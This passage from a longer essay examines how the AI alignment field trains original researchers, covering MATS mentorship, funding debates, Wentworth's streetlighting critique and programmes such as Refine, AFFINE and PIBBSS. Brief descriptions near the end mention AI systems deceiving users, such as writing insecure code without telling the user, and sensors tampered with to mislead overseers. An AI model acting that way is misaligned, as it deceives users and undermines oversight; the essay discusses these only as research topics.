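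Stipends matter a great deal when supervisors have room for more juniors but there is no money to pay them, as may have been the case after FTX collapsed. Once every supervisor is fully occupied, more stipends only lengthen the queue for supervision. Money might still speed up growth if donors spend it on things like longer fellowships, which could shorten training or help more juniors become supervisors.

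Doubling the number of juniors per senior looks best in the table, but that result assumes each junior would still learn as much. If each got half the attention and was half as likely to become a supervisor, growth would stay at 19%. More fellowships would not be enough either, because a ten-week fellowship covers only about 5% of a four-year training and someone has to supervise the rest.

How fast the number of original researchers can grow depends on who can train them. If any good supervisor can, that number should grow along with the field. But suppose only an original researcher can train another, the training takes eight years, and one junior in 20 succeeds. With three juniors each, 100 original researchers would become just 115 after eight years, and paying for ordinary supervisors would not change that.

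Original researchers may not help much as mentors if they train people for other kinds of work. Kidd asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom MATS gives as an example of a Connector, how he would make more people like himself. Shlegeris said he would probably have them read game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology, where he finds his own ideas. Yet according to Kidd, the fellows Shlegeris mentors at MATS typically train as Iterators.

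### Managers and founders

Most people who hold this view would therefore spend additional money on getting more out of existing supervisors. One way is to hire research managers, who keep projects moving and support the researchers. In the discussion of MATS's 2024 report, a member of the MATS team estimated that each manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators. Many interviewees had asked for something like 50 Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team replied that management was the most important role the team was hiring for, and that a lack of managers would probably limit its growth.

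Research managers do not need to be great researchers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published in January 2026 after a conversation with Kidd, suggests that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. It adds that such managers are hard to find because people who care about AI safety generally want to do research themselves. These managers could free a senior researcher from scheduling and personnel problems. They are less likely to teach junior researchers which questions are worth asking, so they may increase the amount of research much faster than the number of original researchers.

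In 2025 some people went further and argued that the pipeline is over-optimised for researchers. Most fellowships select for research ability, so a person who would make an excellent manager or advocate is either rejected or never applies. Organisations then fill management jobs with former researchers, who may be better at research than at management. Kidd partly agrees. His staff have told him that when they say they work in operations, people look disappointed. But he thinks technical knowledge is harder to pick up on the job than operational skill, which is a reason to keep turning some researchers into managers.

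Kidd's main proposal is to encourage founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), he reports that mentor applications to MATS grow by half each year and fellow applications grow even faster, while the number of working researchers grows by only a quarter. At that rate the field would be about six times larger in eight years, and he would like it to be 10 to 100 times larger. Growing a hundredfold in eight years would require growth of 78% a year. If training takes four years, each senior researcher would have to produce nine more every four years.

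Kidd blames the shortage of founders largely on status. Researchers usually get more prestige, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers, so people who might have started an organisation do research instead. He wants podcasts and career advisers to give founders more attention, and funders to explicitly invite proposals for new organisations. He argues that directions such as AI control can absorb many more researchers, in response to the objection that the field lacks ideas worth scaling up. If ideas are scarce, he would pay for prizes and for programmes that help people develop new agendas. He acknowledges that being a founder gives him a conflict of interest and that many of his claims have less support than he would like.

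Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research and mentors for MATS, replied that founders usually need experience in the field first, because they constantly make hard judgements without a mentor and often get no clear feedback when they are wrong. He struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Kidd answered that people learn to found organisations by doing it, and pointed out that Nanda had few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him.

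If Nanda is right, a new research organisation occupies one of the senior people the field is short of. It makes the field grow faster only if that person supervises more juniors there than in their old job, or if the organisation hires other senior people who have time to spare.

### Choosing the mentors

There may be more senior researchers with time to mentor than talk of a shortage suggests. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, and MATS expected to accept 80. Kidd told Haimes that 275 people applied to mentor in a later summer programme and that MATS rejected about 80% of them. He thinks at least 100 of the mentors MATS has turned away met its standard, and he passes their names to other programmes.

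Kidd nevertheless calls mentorship the main bottleneck. This is compatible with the surplus of mentors, because mentoring a fellow for ten weeks is a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee for years. Perhaps supervision runs short only when fellows look for jobs. But the surplus means that funding more fellowship places could still train more people, at least for ten weeks.

The choice of mentors also affects which research directions the next generation learns. Kidd selected many of the early mentors himself, from people whose writing had influenced him or who worked near him in Berkeley. As the programme grew, he decided that this was an arbitrary way to steer a field. MATS now uses what it calls a chain of trust, in which it picks advisers, the advisers rate mentors, the mentors choose fellows, and the fellows often choose their projects. In the winter 2024–25 round, 12 advisers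 shared the applications. MATS generally accepted mentors with an average rating of at least seven out of ten, and took some rated between five and seven to widen the range of research. The summer round used 30 advisers, and about half of the accepted mentors came from the middle of the ratings, where MATS made its own choices, including some long shots.

The chain of trust depends on the judgement of the advisers at its start. Kidd built the original committee from experts whom Open Philanthropy consulted, or would have consulted, about its own grants, though he says MATS has not asked the funder to approve its choices in years. A reader of the published account objected that it described the advisers only in aggregate, and that outsiders could not trust their judgement without names. Another critic thought MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment.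 Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two people, and that the committee which informed the decision included experts in their field. The critic, who also called MATS the most impressively run organisation they had encountered, rejected deference to a committee as an excuse because they believed most of the field was wrong about what to work on. Yudkowsky would raise the same objection. MATS's reserved places let in some unpopular directions, but someone still has to choose which ones.

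### What prestige attracts

Kidd's plan would make the field larger and more prestigious, and he trusts programmes to reject applicants who are not good enough. But Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, thinks that people who believe they deserve a place learn what selectors look for and imitate it, which makes every test less informative. In the worst case, the people a programme meant to exclude organise to lower its standards. He thinks the danger is greater now that AI safety training can lead to some of the best-paid and most prestigious jobs in the world.

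Kidd answered that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants and that MATS had raised its standards with every programme for four years. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentors' ratings of fellows and scores on coding tests rose. Habryka was astonished, because he thought the typical fellow had become worse. He claimed that half of the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. He thought the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were applying for the wrong reasons, and he suspected that ratings had risen because newer mentors mainly wanted machine-learning skill.

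Kidd rejected the claim about half the fellows but agreed with much of the explanation for the ratings. He considers it an improvement that more mentors now care mainly about carrying out research well. He also thinks Connectors make up a smaller share of each cohort than before, although their number has probably grown with the programme. So the two men partly disagree about what makes a good fellow, which a coding test cannot settle.

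Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programmes gave a more mixed account. They thought quality had fallen slightly, with fewer people who greatly impressed them, though the earlier cohort also had more who were very incompetent. Some fellows in the later programme seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. Another reader suggested an innocent explanation for the change, which was that the first cohorts drew on people who had cared about AI safety for years, most of whom had already taken part.

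Even honest newcomers can arrive too quickly. One reader compared Kidd's plan to "Eternal September", early internet users' name for the period when new people joined their forums faster than they could learn the customs. The reader pointed out that solving this problem through strict selection takes up skilled people's time and makes them more likely to overlook a good candidate in a large pile of applications. An unusual applicant with a new idea may be especially easy to miss, and the people best able to notice her are the senior researchers whom the field needs as supervisors.

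## The view that funding has been too small, too short or aimed at the wrong people

Some critics think the field has never seriously tried to use funding to produce original researchers. In their view, ten-week fellowships and $40,000 grants are poor evidence of what larger or longer funding, or funding for different people, could achieve. Some mainly want to spend more, while others want to fund different people and think the present system drives away anyone who attempts the hardest problems.

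### Spending like a state

One advocate of much larger alignment projects argued that if very few people can contribute, finding and developing them may be so expensive that the field is short of money. Most researchers who fear extinction from AI think it is short of talent instead. The advocate compared the search for such people to that of top basketball teams, which check on almost anyone over seven feet tall, and wanted alignment projects on the scale of an earlier government effort. For much of the twentieth century, the United States government spent freely on finding talented physicists and mathematicians and giving them what they needed.

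The advocate suggested a lifelong income for everyone who works only on alignment, a town where they could all live rent-free, a network of universities devoted to the subject, and intensive training from childhood. The advocate also suggested well-funded research into whether people can learn a security mindset, and how quickly. This would cost far less than a university and would improve on the best evidence so far, which is Yudkowsky's account of failing to train a successor. A cheaper suggestion was an office of mathematicians to check and formalise theorists' results, work that can otherwise take months.

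Donors could now fund some of this without government money. Paying $100,000 a year to each of the roughly 600 technical workers in the 2025 tally would cost $60m, about 3% of what Manifund expects donors to give in 2026. But a guaranteed income would also attract people who only claim to work on alignment, and someone would have to decide who qualified.

The Manhattan Project, which advocates of more spending often cite, is a better precedent for hiring original scientists than for creating them. One critic pointed out that it recruited the leading figures of a thriving field and gave them a concrete engineering problem. The project spent its money gathering and equipping scientists whom universities had already trained, and it produced little new nuclear theory.

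### Paying the best people directly

In 2022, when effective altruist donors had about $46bn and seemed unsure how to spend it, several people asked online why organisations such as MIRI did not simply hire the best minds available. They argued that employers should raise salaries until enough good people applied. One suggested paying Terence Tao, among the most accomplished living mathematicians, $500,000 to spend six months of each year on alignment. Another would have paid up to $10m.

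Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that money works well when an employer can easily measure what it wants. Otherwise, he argued, the few people able to judge the work have to spend their time reading each report, checking it and hearing the argument for why it matters. He also doubted that salaries motivate people enough. If they did, he reasoned, MIRI would already receive useful proofs from strangers who wanted a job and cared nothing about AI risk, and he had never heard of that happening.

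His last reason was that researchers vary enormously in productivity. He guessed that the best are 100 times as productive as those at the 95th percentile, and that people around the 70th percentile do more harm than good. If so, a funder that misses one of the best researchers would need 100 at the 95th percentile to make up for it.

Kokotajlo's evidence about applicants is weak because MIRI made it hard to apply. Its website advised would-be research fellows to attend a workshop, go to several local meetups and publish original ideas online first. One reader found no workshop later than 2018, and worked out that the meetup nearest to Tao's office was a six-hour drive away. The reader suggested paying a headhunting firm $50,000 to $100,000 per hire. A software engineer who had written about a problem MIRI said it cared about waited months for a reply and got one dismissive sentence. A former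 employee who had worked on recruitment said MIRI had made only a half-hearted effort, mainly because it lacked strong managers.

Someone else reported that people had offered a few leading academics more than $500,000 a year, and that those in computer science were used to such offers and often refused. It is hard to learn much from the refusals without knowing who made the offers, how many there were or what the work was.

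Another objection was that high pay might buy the wrong thing. The example was OpenAI, which spent heavily on talented people, partly to make AI safe. Yudkowsky thinks it made the danger worse. When someone answered that OpenAI had failed to reward safety work, a critic replied that buyers get what they pay for, which may not be what they want. The king choosing among smallpox remedies had the same difficulty. A government can pay for progress on a bomb because it can see whether the bomb explodes, and a company can pay for a more capable model because it can see whether the model has improved, but nobody can measure alignment nearly as well.

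OpenAI is an imperfect example because it set out to build powerful AI as well as to make it safe. An organisation that hired only for safety might do better. OpenAI also employed Paul Christiano, one of MATS's examples of a Connector. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a critique of how little serious work the field does, notes that he led OpenAI's alignment team.

One participant suggested that a funder could save experts' time by inviting a large amount of research, having them review a random sample and paying for the work they judged good. If the experts read one paper in ten and the funder paid ten times as much for the good ones, authors could expect the same average reward as if the experts had read everything. This would help a field whose experts are good judges but busy, but not one whose experts disagree about what good work is.

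### Alice leaves and Bob stays

John Wentworth, who had written about why rich buyers cannot identify real experts, turned to researchers' own choices in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024). He opens with the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Wentworth thinks most of the field is "streetlighting", working on what is easy to make progress on instead of what matters most. He does not try to prove this but refers doubters to earlier essays and asks how it happened.

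Most of his answer is a story about Alice and Bob, two new computer science graduates who join a fellowship or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when faulty or tampered-with sensors mislead the people watching it. After a few months she understands why the problem is so hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge find the truth. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

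Everyone in the story can be honest and sensible. Alice is right that she has made no progress, and a funder who stopped paying her would be right that she had nothing to show. Bob has clearly made progress on something, but it is very hard to tell whether it matters, so the field keeps people like him. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, but argues that the field would fill up with people working on them either way.

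If people who choose hard problems give up more often than those who choose easy ones, the field can end up working mostly on easy problems. Suppose 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones, and each year 70% of the first group and 20% of the second give up. After three years, about one person is still working on a hard problem and 26 are working on easy ones. Doubling the number of newcomers would raise those figures to about three and 51, so about 95% of the remaining researchers would still be working on easy problems.

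Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in a similar way. In his example, the head of a company racing to build advanced AI consults two safety thinkers, one of whom believes alignment is incompatible with racing. The company adopts the other's view, or a distorted version that suits it even better. Researchers who want a job there have a reason to work within that view.

### The flinch

Selection does not explain why so many newcomers choose easy problems in the first place. Wentworth explains this with a third character, Carol, who also studies latent knowledge. She notices that tampering with sensors could make a problem undetectable, and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve it without trusting the sensors. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. She sees nowhere to begin, and within seconds flinches and turns back to something easier.

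Carol comes up with the excuse afterwards. She may add an assumption that removes the difficulty, or say that her work will help with early AI systems, which can then solve the rest. Most often she doesn't think about it, because her friends treat her work as useful. Wentworth believes that if someone argues her out of one excuse, she will soon find another.

This explanation is hard to test, because a researcher with good reasons for choosing an easier problem would look just like Carol. Wentworth mentions a workshop where people were asked to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt, and apparently kept adding assumptions that made the levels simpler. Unlike open research problems, these puzzles have known solutions, so an observer can tell when someone has assumed the difficulty away.

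Researchers who read the essay disagreed about whether the flinch happens. One doubted it, because people in the field win respect for pointing out new difficulties. Another said that five years earlier people had openly admitted that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat and have friends. A third had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable work. Most of these accounts also fit the simpler explanation that people choose work they can get paid for.

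Several readers described that pressure. One had tried several times to work on the hard problems for months without funding or colleagues, and burned out each time. Another had stopped writing papers for their own sake and said they would have stopped sooner if not for short grants that required visible progress. A defender of MATS agreed that fellows should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to have one or two years of unconditional funding.

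Longer grants would keep Alice in the field but would not give her an idea. Paying her to write up why she failed would be a cheaper way to get something from her work. One reader thought that unreported failures draw people towards directions that merely look successful. Another recalled that cognitive neuroscientists had wasted a lot of effort repeating studies whose null results nobody had published. Even if Alice never returned to the field, a good account of her dead end could save another researcher several months.

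### Recruiting physicists

Wentworth would rather find people who can make progress on the hard problems, since they have no reason to avoid those problems or leave the field. In his experience these are most often physicists, and he thinks they need roughly the knowledge of a physics postdoc, a researcher in a temporary post after a doctorate. He has only an undergraduate degree and says the knowledge matters more than the degree. In the discussion of his essay, he explained that physicists know a lot of applied mathematics, so they can recognize when a new problem resembles a familiar one and use the same tools.

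He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he thinks attract fairly typical science students from fairly typical universities. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. If he is right, fellowships are unlikely to help much, but a funder could still pay for the years of study or hire people who have already done them.

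MATS's records contradict part of this account. Kidd replied that only about 20% of fellows in the last four or so programmes were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. In the most recent round, more applicants came through personal recommendations, posts on X, online courses, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours than through student groups. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reported that 13% of that summer's 60 fellows had a doctorate and another 10% were working towards one.

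Wentworth was therefore wrong about who joins the largest fellowship, but his main complaint may still hold. Most of those fellows had no doctorate, and he thinks a doctorate in physics gives people more general technical skill than one in nearly any other technical subject, including machine learning. Kidd's case counts against Wentworth's theory, though, because training in physics evidently did not lead Kidd to Wentworth's view of what matters. MATS says Kidd has a PhD in physics from the University of Queensland, and he runs the kind of programme that Wentworth thinks produces Bobs.

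His best evidence comes from ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, where he met people who saw ways to attack the hard problems and were working on them. But people go to a theory conference because they already have theories to discuss. Physicists who had tried alignment and given up would not have attended, just as Alice leaves the field. One reader asked whether anyone had checked if physics postdocs make progress on these problems or just stay stuck for longer, and whether the conference had led to anything half a year later.

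Others thought he was looking for the wrong quality. One researcher argued that work in an unsettled field takes creativity, careful judgement and a willingness to stay confused for years, as Darwin and Einstein did before they had publishable results on their main questions. A sceptic replied that they had not yet seen promising work of this kind from anyone who wasn't also visibly very clever. If patience matters most, funders should wait longer for results as well as recruit different people.

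### Whether the light is in the wrong place

Searching under the streetlight can make sense if the drunk in the joke isn't sure where he lost his keys. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they are under the light, where he would certainly find them, and an 80% chance that they are in the dark park, where he would have a one in ten chance of finding them. He should search under the light, because his overall chance of success is 20% there and 8% in the park. One reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* made this objection without the numbers, saying that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible choice of tractable problems. The reviewer also thought the essay did more harm than good.

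Once hundreds of researchers have worked on the more tractable problems, another adds little there and may do more good on harder ones. A funder could therefore accept that most researchers have chosen sensibly and still pay the next one to work on something harder. Wentworth needs a stronger claim, because he thinks most current work contributes nothing to the hard problems. That amounts to saying that the answers almost certainly lie outside the tractable ones.

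Researchers can also spend too long on a hard problem. One critic guessed that sticking with a failed approach had historically done as much damage as streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are easy to work on rather than important. The critic noted that many of the leading research agendas of 2018 had made little progress, and argued that most theorists must be wrong about which problems are central, since they disagree. A stubborn researcher may spend ten years on a question that turns out not to matter.

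Leo Gao, another researcher, objected that most work in any field is poor, often predictably, and that a few people make progress anyway. He compared alignment to natural language processing, where many experts dismissed neural networks as shallow and ignored early papers that later proved important. Wentworth agreed that 90% of everything is bad, but said that in alignment the bad work is also what succeeds and spreads. Gao replied that this had been true of AI in general, which had still progressed.

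Wentworth then conceded that interpretability was closer to the healthy field he had in mind, and that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expects to have. Interpretability is popular, well funded and full of Iterators. If it can escape the pressures he describes, easy feedback and steady money do not always ruin a field.

The same reviewer who raised tractability estimated that about 80% of the essay was someone who likes physics-style theory complaining that other people have different tastes. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is equally scathing about the field's efforts, but it is sceptical of Christiano's mathematical research on the grounds that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and crude tricks. It would direct new money towards the kind of work that Wentworth wants to move away from.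 This disagreement matters to funders because even those who accept that the field has backed the wrong people still have to decide which of these approaches to fund.

### A community of their own

Wentworth wants his physicists to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they reward each other for progress on hard problems. MIRI's experience may show the risks of such separation. A researcher it had supported credited it with important work, but said it had also suffered from an echo chamber, poor organisation and too little interest in earlier research.

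Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped to organise ILIAD, had mixed feelings about Wentworth's praise. He shared some of Wentworth's concerns and considers mathematical theory neglected and perhaps crucial, but he did not want the conference drawn into a culture war. He called blanket dismissals of mainstream work silly and listed examples he valued, including research on debate, Bob's subject. He also thought alarming demonstrations of AI behaviour probably influence policy more than long theoretical essays. He expects theory, if it succeeds, to do so by engaging with ordinary experimental work, which would be harder for a separate community. He worried that insulting other researchers would make theory harder to promote.

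Someone who replied to him thought the mainstream work was valuable but far less neglected, so an extra researcher would now do more good on foundations. They feared that attracting people and money to theory would get harder as the field grew. That is a reason to give theorists their own funding, which they could have while staying in contact with other researchers.

One reader of the essay, a physics doctoral student worried about AI, asked how to find out whether they had anything to contribute, and feared that MATS would lead them into streetlighting. Some replied that even a useless project there would teach the student about the field and let them argue with people who knew it. Another thought that MATS would use up the student's energy and push them towards fashionable topics, and that they would do better to think about the problem from scratch on $30,000 a year.

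A funder could try both by supporting 40 such physicists for a year, half in fellowships and half on their own. At that rate, the stipends would cost $1.2m. Wentworth and the MATS mentors would first have to agree on what counts as progress, since each might otherwise prefer the group that shared their taste.

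## Can originality be taught, or only found?

A few programmes have tried to produce original researchers directly. One was Refine, which ran from August to October 2022 at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Adam Shimi, who designed and led it, wanted more people like Wentworth, Christiano and Hubinger, who each had their own research agenda. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* describes the aim as creating researchers with "their own radically different agendas" instead of more followers of established ones.

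### Five people at Refine

Shimi thought apprenticeship was partly to blame. Newcomers who learned the field from a mentor also picked up the mentor's assumptions about what the problem was, and later found it hard to see the problem any other way. But newcomers without a mentor got almost no feedback, because they knew nobody who could give it. When Conjecture announced Refine, it added that many people wrongly believed they had to read all the earlier literature, or master mathematics and philosophy, before they could contribute.

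Refine, funded by the LTFF, gave five people a stipend, travel and housing for three months. Two of them already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot by themselves, and one was fairly new to it. The plan was to spend the first two weeks reading and debating the history of science and how anyone can know whether an approach to alignment works. For the other ten weeks, each participant would propose an idea and discuss its assumptions and failings with Shimi. The participant would pursue any good question the discussion raised, or, if neither saw a way to improve the idea, write it up and start on another. Shimi acted as a generalist mentor who could find strengths and flaws in almost any approach without drawing people towards his own.

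Shimi scored the result as zero out of five when judging it only by the original aim. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but not ones radically different from established approaches. A third was still working out an agenda, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth felt they needed more training before working on alignment.

He was pleased with much else. The group published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers share their work, and several established researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply. Some participants had worked on alignment before they came, so not all of that understanding came from Refine. All five said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had helped them more than what they would have done otherwise.

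Shimi blamed the zero on recruitment, selection and teaching. Conjecture had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, which drew similar people and gave it no chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist, for example. It needed participants who wanted to start conceptual work at once, could bear the hardships of independent research, had ideas of their own and could learn from mistakes. Most did well on these criteria, but each had at least one weakness. Shimi had spent much of the teaching on two of his own concepts and on feedback. He now thought participants should have started with a quick tour of the field, explicit exercises, and looking for flaws in every existing account of the problem.

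Conjecture had promised something close to this in its call for applicants, with a first month on rival accounts of alignment and their assumptions. The final schedule allowed only two weeks, mostly for more general questions about knowledge, with a reading group beforehand to cover the rival accounts.

He also came to doubt the aim. Training people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what someone must actually do to solve alignment, to the next generation. That might make sense if there were plenty of time, or if he had no ideas of his own. But he had a research plan at Conjecture, and thought he was worse at field-building than nearly everyone else doing it. He ended Refine after one cohort. In effect, he chose his own research over training successors, which is one reason why mentors with their own research directions are scarce.

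Someone who had discussed the programme with Shimi found his score a bit harsh. This person argued that even if the organisers did everything right, few participants would find a genuinely new direction, and the most common success would be a variation on an existing one. Another commentator suggested asking established thinkers whether the participants seemed well on the way to new directions. That would give an answer sooner, but the judges would share the assumptions Refine was meant to escape.

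### How little five people can prove

A result of zero out of five is very weak evidence about whether a programme like Refine can work. If each participant independently has a probability *p* of becoming an original researcher, the chance that none of the five succeeds is (1 − *p*)^5. That chance falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 45%, so the result is compatible with any true success rate up to about 45% at the usual 95% level.

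The number of people needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| True success rate | Chance of no success among five people | People needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 2% | 90% | 149 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |

If each participant had a 2% chance of succeeding, Conjecture would have needed to run 30 cohorts of Refine's size before having no successes became surprising. Even a 2% success rate might be worth paying for. Refine's result can rule out only the possibility that most people chosen this way would succeed.

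Showing that a programme teaches originality would take far more people, because some participants might have succeeded without it. Suppose 2% of strong applicants open a new direction on their own and the programme doubles this to 4%. A study would need about 1,100 people in the programme and 1,100 similar people outside it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total is roughly the number of people who will complete an AI safety fellowship anywhere in 2026, and half of them would have to go without a fellowship.

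### What Refine's participants did next

The score also came within weeks of the programme's end, too early to know who would start work that others took up. One participant, Tamsin Leake, later founded a research organisation. In *Orthogonal a new agent foundations alignment organization*, she says that it will work directly on alignment theory, and she hopes to use the time gained when other AI organisations restrain their systems. Founding an organisation around one's own ideas is closer to Refine's aim than anything Shimi could count in 2022, though the ideas would still have to attract other researchers.

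Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another participant, helped organise the ILIAD conference, where Wentworth met the theorists he found promising. He has also contributed to two of the research directions described below, but other people led both. A strict judge would probably still credit Refine with no original researchers, though a more generous one might credit it with one.

Two other members of Orthogonal later helped run a second attempt to train people for foundational work, and Linda Linsefors, also from Refine's cohort, was one of the mentors.

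### A month without output at AFFINE

In spring 2026, AFFINE, founded by Mateusz Bagiński, brought thirty people to a chateau in the Czech countryside for a month-long seminar. The organisers thought that programmes which demand results within months push newcomers into accepting someone else's view of the alignment problem, because they can't produce anything that quickly otherwise. They wanted participants to study the whole problem for a while without trying to solve any of it. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), written to raise money for the seminar, warned donors not to expect promising new research from it.

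Participants did much of the teaching at AFFINE. The organisers built an app that held reading material and let people list topics they could explain, so that others could book sessions with them. They reasoned that people have to reorganise what they know to teach it. They also thought that good mentors were scarce, and that learning under a single mentor discourages the initiative a future leader needs. The organisers thanked nineteen mentors by name, though some came only briefly, so AFFINE was not a good test of doing without mentors.

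The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them by their output or by how many concepts they learned. Participants did not believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant recalled a compulsory meeting halfway through the month where the organisers told everyone to stop because they were focusing far too much on producing visible results. In the organisers' view, what finally worked was saying openly that they wanted only ambitious theory, of a kind nobody could make much progress on within a month.

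The participants had some reason for suspicion. The fundraising proposal had said that Bagiński would continuously assess how the seminar was going for everyone, and that about ten of the most promising people might continue into a paid, year-long fellowship. Stating the goal still left them with a standard to meet. Someone who wanted to impress the organisers now knew to work on ambitious theory, and a month later nobody could easily tell whether they had thought hard or just chosen an impressive subject.

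AFFINE says it cannot measure whether participants thought freely, though it believes they eventually did. Its figures are satisfaction ratings. On average, participants rated how strongly they would recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of ten and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6, and they were still in touch with about seven others a month later. Refine's participants were just as enthusiastic, but its director thought the programme had missed its aim, so ratings like these are weak evidence of originality. AFFINE's organisers write that the numbers don't matter, and they have scheduled a second seminar for January.

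### Exercises for judgement

Johannes Mayer, an alignment researcher, objected before the seminar that AFFINE's proposal did not explain how people become good at alignment research. When he had tried to teach it, he had struggled most with getting students to seriously attempt the hard problems. They drifted towards something tractable or went off to study mathematics, which is hard but has a clear path. Bagiński replied that newcomers should first learn which approaches predictably fail and why. He also planned to put a lot of effort into passing on research skills, but did not expect most people to acquire them. Mayer later became one of AFFINE's mentors.

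AFFINE plans to include an exercise called builder-breaker next time. One person proposes a strategy for aligning an AI system, and another invents a situation in which it would fail. The first person then has to repair or replace the strategy. Christiano and his colleagues used this method in their research on eliciting latent knowledge. It gives people feedback within minutes on a problem where experiments might take years, and makes awkward cases harder to overlook. However, someone can become expert at finding flaws in other people's strategies without ever having one of their own to propose.

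Chris Olah has suggested an exercise aimed more directly at research taste. A student writes down a list of research ideas, asks a mentor to rate each one out of ten, and discusses the ratings that surprise them. This lets a student test their judgement on many ideas without spending months on each. But a student whose ratings move closer to the mentor's has learned to predict the mentor, and can pick up bad taste this way as easily as good taste.

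Programmes could instead test students by asking them to predict the results of finished but unpublished experiments. If their predictions became more accurate across experiments from several laboratories, they would have learned more than one person's preferences. Neither Refine nor AFFINE reported before-and-after scores on such an exercise. Even a large improvement would mainly show better judgement about questions that somebody had already thought to ask, and Iterators need that judgement as much as Connectors do.

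### Looking for people who already think differently

The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has relied more on finding unusual people than on teaching them to be original. It pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy with mentors in AI safety. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. A programme in Cape Town has reused its methods, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

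Before the first PIBBSS fellowship in 2022, some people doubted that researchers from such varied fields would commit to working on alignment. Afterwards, PIBBSS reported preliminary evidence that the programme could change people's careers, but admitted that it needed to improve at reaching social scientists and teaching the technical side of machine-learning safety.

In 2023 the programme accepted 18 fellows and 11 mentors. A few fellows pursued their own ideas without a mentor, and Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran the programme, thought this essentially worked well. They had allowed it only for people who had already shown they could work independently, so the result is better evidence about selection than about the value of mentors. One mentor, a long-standing alignment researcher, gave a fellow a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in the field.

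The PIBBSS organisers were much more excited about the 2023 research than the 2022 research. But the average fellow in 2023 had about three more years of research experience, and the programme had also added a six-week residency, regular project reports and a closing symposium. Either change could explain the improvement. In 2024 the fellows were more senior again, and PIBBSS credited their seniority for more sophisticated and complete work. Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcome gave it at least seven out of ten.

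Most of the 2024 projects that PIBBSS highlighted applied skills from other fields to an existing research direction. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break up a language model's internal activity into separate features. He found that the features occur together in an uneven pattern instead of independently. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, worked out further terms of a formula in singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how models learn. One mentor described an interpretability project as a 70th percentile paper in its area. These are good results for three months' work, but so far they extend existing research.

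In January 2024, PIBBSS began to support some researchers for longer through an affiliate programme. One affiliate, Adam Shai, had come from neuroscience. A language model cannot observe the hidden process that generated its text, so to predict the next word it has to track which state that process might be in. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used the theory of optimal prediction to work out what shape these changing estimates, or belief states, should form, and found that shape inside trained models. The work began elsewhere, but PIBBSS gave Shai the time and money to continue it.

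Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records that Open Philanthropy recommended $1,686,290 in April 2025 for another summer fellowship. A joint residency with ILIAD's organisers has since grown into two programmes in London. Iliad now chooses people with exceptional ability in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science and teaches them about alignment for a month. Those who do very well may enter a fellowship where they do individual research with a mentor. If that fellowship produces original work, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the month of teaching helped people or just identified the best of them.

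### Where eight directions came from

Another way to look for the effects of training is to examine the field's existing research directions. The table lists eight that other researchers have taken up, some much more widely than others. Several companies have worked on learned optimisation and emergent misalignment, while only a small group works on infra-Bayesianism.

Natural abstractions is Wentworth's theory that many different minds would come to use the same high-level concepts because the structure of the world favours them. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a mathematical theory of how an agent should learn when the world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right. Shard theory compares how training shapes an AI system's values with how people acquire theirs during their lives. Emergent misalignment is the finding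 that training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations.

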